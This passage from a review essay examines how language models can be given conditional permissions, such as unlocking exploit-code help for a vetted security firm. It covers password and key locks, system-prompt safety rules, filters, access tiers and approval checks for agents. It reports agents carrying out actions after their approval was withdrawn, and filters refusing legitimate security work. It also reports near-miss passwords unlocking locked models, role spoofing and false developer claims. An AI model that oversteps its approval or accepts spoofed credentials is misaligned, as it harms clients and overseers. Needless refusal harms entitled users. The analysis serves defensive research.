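Greenblatt and colleagues also gave some models a separate password for each subject. These passwords worked less well, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. Later fine-tuning such a model on one subject often restored its performance on the others. Permissions that look separate while a model is in use may therefore depend on shared weights, and later training could undo several at once.

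Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, came closer to teaching models a permission by training them to refuse restricted questions unless the system prompt contained a key of ten random tokens. They used preference training, which makes one reply more likely than another. The preferred reply to a restricted question was a detailed answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent.

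In one experiment, the restricted questions were medical. Three Llama models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in 99.7% to 100% of cases, compared with 60% for a model that always answers. In another, the restricted questions concerned a group of invented authors. The models were right in 94.8% to 98.1% of cases, but a model that always answers would already score 90.9% on this test. Liu and colleagues measured how often the models refused restricted questions asked without the key, but not how often they refused harmful requests in general.

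Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every restricted question. The researchers conclude that only an exact match works. But a random key has almost nothing in common with the real one, so they did not test keys that were nearly right.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) did test near misses, on a different password-locked model. Some altered or wrong passwords unlocked the model, raising a measure of dangerous answers to between 0.14 and 0.55 above the base model's level. Ordinary password software requires an exact match, but a model that has learned to recognise a password may respond to anything similar enough, like the gate in the earlier worked example that still opened at p = 0.9. When the researchers used a newly invented token instead of a typed password, near misses did not raise the measure above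 the base model's level.

A user with a genuine credential can also ask about a subject it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues trained their own version of SudoLM on the WMDP questions, replacing the key with permission labels. The three models answered 4% to 18% of questions from public users, but 79% to 100% of questions from users whose label was for another subject. They had apparently learned that any label unlocks every subject, which is the context cut from the worked example. With such a model, a firm with permission for exploit code would also get answers about biological hazards.

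This comparison may be unfair to SudoLM, which Liu and colleagues designed for a single key. Li and colleagues also trained SudoLM at a much lower learning rate than their own method. They chose that rate after a search, but their own method failed to distinguish the labels when they trained it at a similarly low rate.

### Safety rules in the system prompt

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow written safety rules that can allow some kinds of harmful content and forbid others. A game studio's rules, for example, might permit violent scenes but not severed limbs. These rules are closer to the firm's case than a password is, because they can lift refusals the model already has.

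The training data covered eight categories of risk, which can be allowed or forbidden in 256 combinations. Zhang and colleagues paired each request with four sets of rules, chosen so that some allowed what the request involved and others didn't. They then scored candidate replies, giving a small penalty for harmful content the rules permitted, a larger one for failing to answer, and the largest for harmful content the rules forbade. A model trained on these scores should answer when the rules permit it and otherwise prefer refusing to breaking them.

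The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as shares of all test requests, including those the rules forbade. The new rules covered weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training.

| Training | Helpful within familiar rules | Helpful but breaks familiar rules | Helpful within new rules | Helpful but breaks new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules in the prompt only | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
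| On good replies only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| On good replies, then on good and bad pairs | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training on good replies made the model give twice as much permitted help, but also break the rules far more often. Adding pairs of good and bad replies removed most of those violations without reducing the permitted help, though the model still broke the rules more than twice as often as before training. In a separate test with 200 requests, human judges rated 77% of replies as helpful within the rules and 8% as helpful but against them. The model struggled most with requests that were only partly allowed.

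Zhang and colleagues measured refusal outside the permission, and the average score on four general safety tests was 98.7% both before and after training. This is the best evidence from these designs that a model can learn conditional permissions and keep its general refusals. But those tests were not designed to detect the leakage that appeared when the system prompt permitted some kinds of harm and the user asked for another. The security firm's model could score well on an ordinary safety test and still help the firm's staff with fraud.

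The researchers trained on many different permissions, so their result may not carry over to a developer who adds just one. They also did not test false credentials. In their design, the model's provider reviews each customer's rules, and ordinary users cannot write them.

### When two situations look the same

Training can't help if the model doesn't receive the information that determines whether a request is authorised. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proved this for two situations that look identical to a system, where one request should be permitted and the other refused. A deterministic rule gives the same output for the same input, so it must get one of them wrong.

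Guessing doesn't improve average accuracy. A system that grants permission with probability p is right with probability p when the request is authorised and 1 − p when it isn't, which averages to one half for any p.

Xiao illustrated the result with 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the retrieved text and the proposed reply were identical but the policy differed. A rule that ignored the policy was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a rule that consulted it was right in all 128. These numbers follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they add no evidence for the proof.

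If an impostor sends exactly the same text as one of the firm's employees, and the model receives nothing else, neither better training data nor a steeper gate would let the model tell them apart. This becomes possible once the input contains something that differs between them and that the impostor can't copy. A label in a protected system prompt can provide that difference if a check outside the model assigned it correctly.

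### Relevance mistaken for authority

A model may also have the information it needs and rely on something else. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four AI models responded to permission pop-ups while operating phone apps. In one pop-up, the Calendar app asked for access to the user's contacts so that the user could share playlists. The researchers showed this same pop-up during a music task and during a calendar task. Neither task needed the permission, so the right response was to deny it or ask the user. These are the numbers of times each model allowed it:

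| Model | During a music task | During a calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 0 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0 of 10 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 9 | 14 of 14 |

Only the task changed. During a calendar task, a request from the Calendar app seems relevant, and the models treated this relevance as authority. The pattern held for a second pop-up, where Qwen's grants rose from 0 of 11 to 12 of 15. The name of the requesting app also mattered. In another calendar-task experiment, the four models together allowed a permission 26 out of 32 times when Calendar asked for it and never when a music player did.

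The security firm faces an equivalent risk when a stranger spends a whole conversation discussing network tests and then asks for exploit code. The request fits the conversation, but the stranger has no more authority than at the start.

When a prompt told the models to compare the permission with the task step by step, they allowed at most 1.5% of unnecessary requests, down from 26% to 69% without it. But they also allowed only 16% to 53% of legitimate requests, down from 68% to 100%. On a smaller set of calendar tasks, some combinations of model and prompt did well on both measures, though no prompt worked for every model. The researchers had not trained these models on permissions, so the results describe how they behave by default.

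Models can sometimes distinguish who a user is from what that user may ask for. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) reports that Qwen and Mistral models accepted a false claim that the user was a verified developer, but replied that this gave the user no new privileges. These replies are weaker evidence than a test of behavior, because a model's description of its own rules may not match how it handles a restricted request.

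### Does the model represent permission separately?

High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned to compare a user's permission with a request. In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) built 4,461 pairs of cases from the database permissions in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). Within each pair, the query and the policy stayed the same but the requester's role changed. A simple text classifier predicted the right decision for 99.19% of the held-out cases. A second classifier, which saw the attempted operation but not the policy, got 100%.

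The permitted role had the same name in every pair, so the classifiers only had to recognise that name. After Shu and Lin shuffled the role names, both classifiers fell to 50% accuracy, while a program that applied the policy directly was still right every time. A language model could combine role and policy in ways these linear classifiers can't, but a permission test still needs similar controls. Chain-of-Authorization avoids this particular shortcut for its subject labels, because each label appears with both permitted and forbidden questions.

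Language models can also take shortcuts. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) trained a two-layer model to track whether each message in a conversation came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The model was nearly perfect on ordinary conversations but misidentified the role when a message imitated another role's content. Its attention patterns suggested that it determined the role from the words of the message rather than from the marker that identified the sender.

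Two studies looked for permissions in the activations of larger models. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models the same question under the permissions of different company departments, such as finance and legal. The activations formed a distinct cluster for each department, mostly in the middle and later layers, although nobody had trained these models on permissions.

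The researchers then steered each activation towards the cluster for the user's department and away from the others. Attacks in which users pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when only the system prompt stated the rules. Software outside the model decided when to intervene, as in the work by Lee and colleagues on conditional steering.

Li and colleagues compared the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B before and after Chain-of-Authorization training. Before training, the activations for prompts with the right label overlapped with those for prompts with the wrong label. This is compatible with the department clusters, because a model can encode which label is in the prompt without encoding whether that label fits the question. A gate for the security firm needs information about whether the label fits.

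After training, the groups still overlapped when Li and colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt, and they separated only once the model had written its check. By then, the activations may have simply reflected the word "match" or "mismatch" that the model had just written. The earlier overlap doesn't prove that the information was missing at that point, because the researchers looked at only one layer and reduced its activations to a two-dimensional plot. A probe on the middle layers might have found it.

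There is stronger evidence that the written check affects the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted contradictory statements into Qwen3-1.7B's check, such as a false mismatch for an authorised user, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. Written reasoning had a similar effect on the model that Yang and colleagues steered. All the reported changes turned answers into refusals, so they don't show how the model would respond if the check wrongly approved a request.

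None of these studies measured the refusal direction in a model trained on permissions. A researcher could give such a model the same exploit request with the right label, a wrong label and no label, and record r̂ᵀx at the end of the prompt and after the written check. If the value was lower at the end of the prompt only with the right label, the model would have combined label and topic before writing the check. If the three values differed only after the check, the permission would depend on the text the model had written.

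## Can a permission be placed outside the refusal mechanism?

The developer can also give the security firm an exception without fine-tuning the general model or changing its activations. The developer can put the exception in the system prompt, in the settings of a filter around the model, in a separate model for vetted customers, or in a check on an AI agent's actions. OpenAI and Anthropic already use the first three.

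### Permissions in the system prompt

A permission in the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model refuses as before in every conversation without that prompt. In conversations with it, the permission works through the model's refusal mechanism and can spread to other topics, like the context cut in the worked example. The permission also depends on who writes the prompt, which is usually the operator, the business building a product on the model, and a fraudster could claim to be a security firm.

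OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, limits what operators can unlock. It ranks rules by who may override them. A user can override the low-ranked rule against gratuitous insults by asking to be mocked. Operators can't lift the rule against erotica and extreme gore, though it has built-in exceptions for contexts such as science, history and art. Nobody can override the highest-ranked rules, called root rules.

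One root rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. It has no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. A model may still translate, summarise or reformat material that the user supplies, so it could summarise exploit code the firm already has but could not write a more dangerous version.

Under these rules, a stated purpose can remove a permission more easily than it can create one. The model should calculate the volume of a bomb unless the person asking shows an intent to build it. If a man gives his age and family details and asks the model to change his political views, the model should offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get a message tailored to someone else by pretending to be that person.

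Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for a few especially high-stakes behaviors and relies more on the model's judgment elsewhere. This lets an operator's reasons count for more but makes the limits of a permission harder to predict.

Neither company guarantees that its models follow these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says such gaps can arise when a model gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in new situations. A model that learns to recognise the firm's name instead of its authorisation would have this problem.

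### Filters around the model

A filter uses separate classifiers to detect possible misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of these safeguards lifted for vetted users.

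An exception like this can be topic-specific. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. This resembles the gated cut because the exception depends on both the user and the subject. Switching off one classifier doesn't change the model's refusal direction, so it can't weaken its refusals to help with fraud.

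A permission placed outside the model can't make the model more willing to help. Anthropic warns that security professionals approved for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives them fewer restrictions, may still encounter refusals from the model as well as blocks from the classifiers. If the model itself refuses to write exploit code, an approved user needs a further exception inside the model.

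The filter on Fable 5 did well in early tests. It kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade the filter during those tasks. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and the model complied with none. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

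Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate can be much higher in security work. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop when someone withdraws an approval. Anthropic's service refused 109 of Fable's 270 runs in one experiment and 107 of 288 in another, all under its cybersecurity category. It refused none of the runs with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

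Users also need to know when a filter has intervened. Two days after the launch, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic would disclose when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Without this notice, the security firm might receive a failed exploit from a weaker model and wrongly conclude that its client's software was safe.

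### Deciding who gets access

When Anthropic first released a Mythos model, it restricted access to the whole model instead of filtering topics. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company feared that similar abilities would soon reach people who would misuse them. In April 2026, it gave the model to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

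Since October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | User limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

The security firm would need Red Team Access. It could qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Work for clients needs separate approval, usually on the condition that clients receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. The prohibitions at every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

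Vetting distinguishes the firm's employees from an impostor who sends the same text, because their accounts differ. But someone could steal an account, so Red Team Access requires sign-in methods that resist phishing, devices controlled by the organization, and background checks. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed the risk of someone diverting the capabilities or compelling an organization to share its access.

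Administrators assign access to a workspace or role rather than to individual requests, so the rest of the company doesn't get the permission. But someone with an approved account could still ask for a test of a network that the client's contract doesn't cover.

A permission of this kind is easy to withdraw because nobody has to retrain the model, but this also makes it less dependable for the people who rely on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The company later restored access.

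### When the exception is a different model

OpenAI uses both a filter and a separately trained model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The first is the ordinary GPT-5.5. The second gives vetted defenders the same model with fewer classifier refusals. The third is GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and offers to a smaller group under closer monitoring.

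In OpenAI's examples, the ordinary service declined to write an exploit for a published vulnerability. The second level wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and ran it successfully against a local test service. The prompt named a server but contained no information about who owned it or whether the owner had agreed, so the permission evidently came from the account rather than the request.

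Keeping the permissive model separate protects ordinary customers, because the model they use doesn't have the extra training that might damage refusals. But GPT-5.5-Cyber was itself trained to be permissive, and earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning a model to comply with one kind of request can weaken its other refusals. If that happened here, the security firm's staff might get help with fraud as well as exploit code. Vetting would limit how many people could take advantage of the weakened refusals, but it wouldn't reduce the range of topics affected.

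OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber includes no tests of whether the model still refuses requests outside security. Penligent, a security vendor, noted that the announcement of the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber also lacked detailed evaluation results. The topic-by-topic comparison proposed earlier would work for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the outside classifiers switched off for both because they could hide a change in the model's own refusals.

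OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with the second level and move to GPT-5.5-Cyber only if refusals still block authorised work, which further limits the risk from leakage.

This concern applies less directly to Mythos 5, because Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5. In the company's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to Opus 4.8's. The tests are relevant to refusal because they included cooperation with users' attempts at misuse, but the announcement gives only an overall level, with no results by topic.

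### Checking permission when an agent acts

An AI agent can carry out a task as well as describe it, and a permission may lapse while it works. Suppose the security firm's agent reads a valid contract, spends an hour preparing a test and then launches it. If the client cancels the contract during that hour, the agent attacks a network without permission.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, a check by the service that carries out the action at the moment the action takes effect. Leaving out some technical conditions, the rule for an action a is

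allowed(a) = there is one approval J such that live(J) and current(J) and covers(J, a)

An approval is live if nobody has withdrawn it, and current if the facts it was based on are still true. It must also cover the exact action, including the target.

The same approval has to meet every condition. Suppose the client approves a test of its network, rebuilds the network, approves a second test, and then withdraws the second approval. Only the first approval is still in force, and it describes the old network. A system that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval that describes the rebuilt network would find one of each and wrongly allow the test.

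Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories describing similar failures in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a relevant change, as when one product ran an approved script that someone had since rewritten. Santos-Grueiro selected advisories that fitted the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

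Telling an agent to respect its permission isn't enough. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and then altered one of these during the task. Some agents received a notice of the alteration, some could look up the current status with a tool, and others had neither. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authorisation:

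| Model | No notice or tool | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused the other runs. The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice, so they could apply the rule, but they often failed to check for changes themselves. With the status tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet checked in only 12.

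Without a notice or the tool, the agents could not discover some of the changes. They could discover 14 of the 36 with their ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authorisation in eight of those 14 cases, and Sonnet did so in nine.

When the service itself checked the approval, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, because the same rule determined what the service blocked and what counted as unauthorised. Checking the approval still made a large difference in a more realistic task, in which agents fixed software and published the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs where someone had silently withdrawn the approval and the service checked only the state of the code. They never did so when the service also checked the approval. In 11 of another 12 runs, they instead published to a test area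 for which they had separate permission.

This kind of check doesn't change the model's refusals and works even if they have weakened. In one set of timing tests, it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. But it protects only actions that pass through the service, and only if its rules include every fact that matters. When one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, the first may issue a single-use pass that stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

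The check also can't take back what the model has already disclosed. It could stop the firm's agent from attacking a network after the contract ends, but once the model has shown someone exploit code, that person can use it elsewhere. Whether the model writes the code still depends on its own refusals or on a filter.
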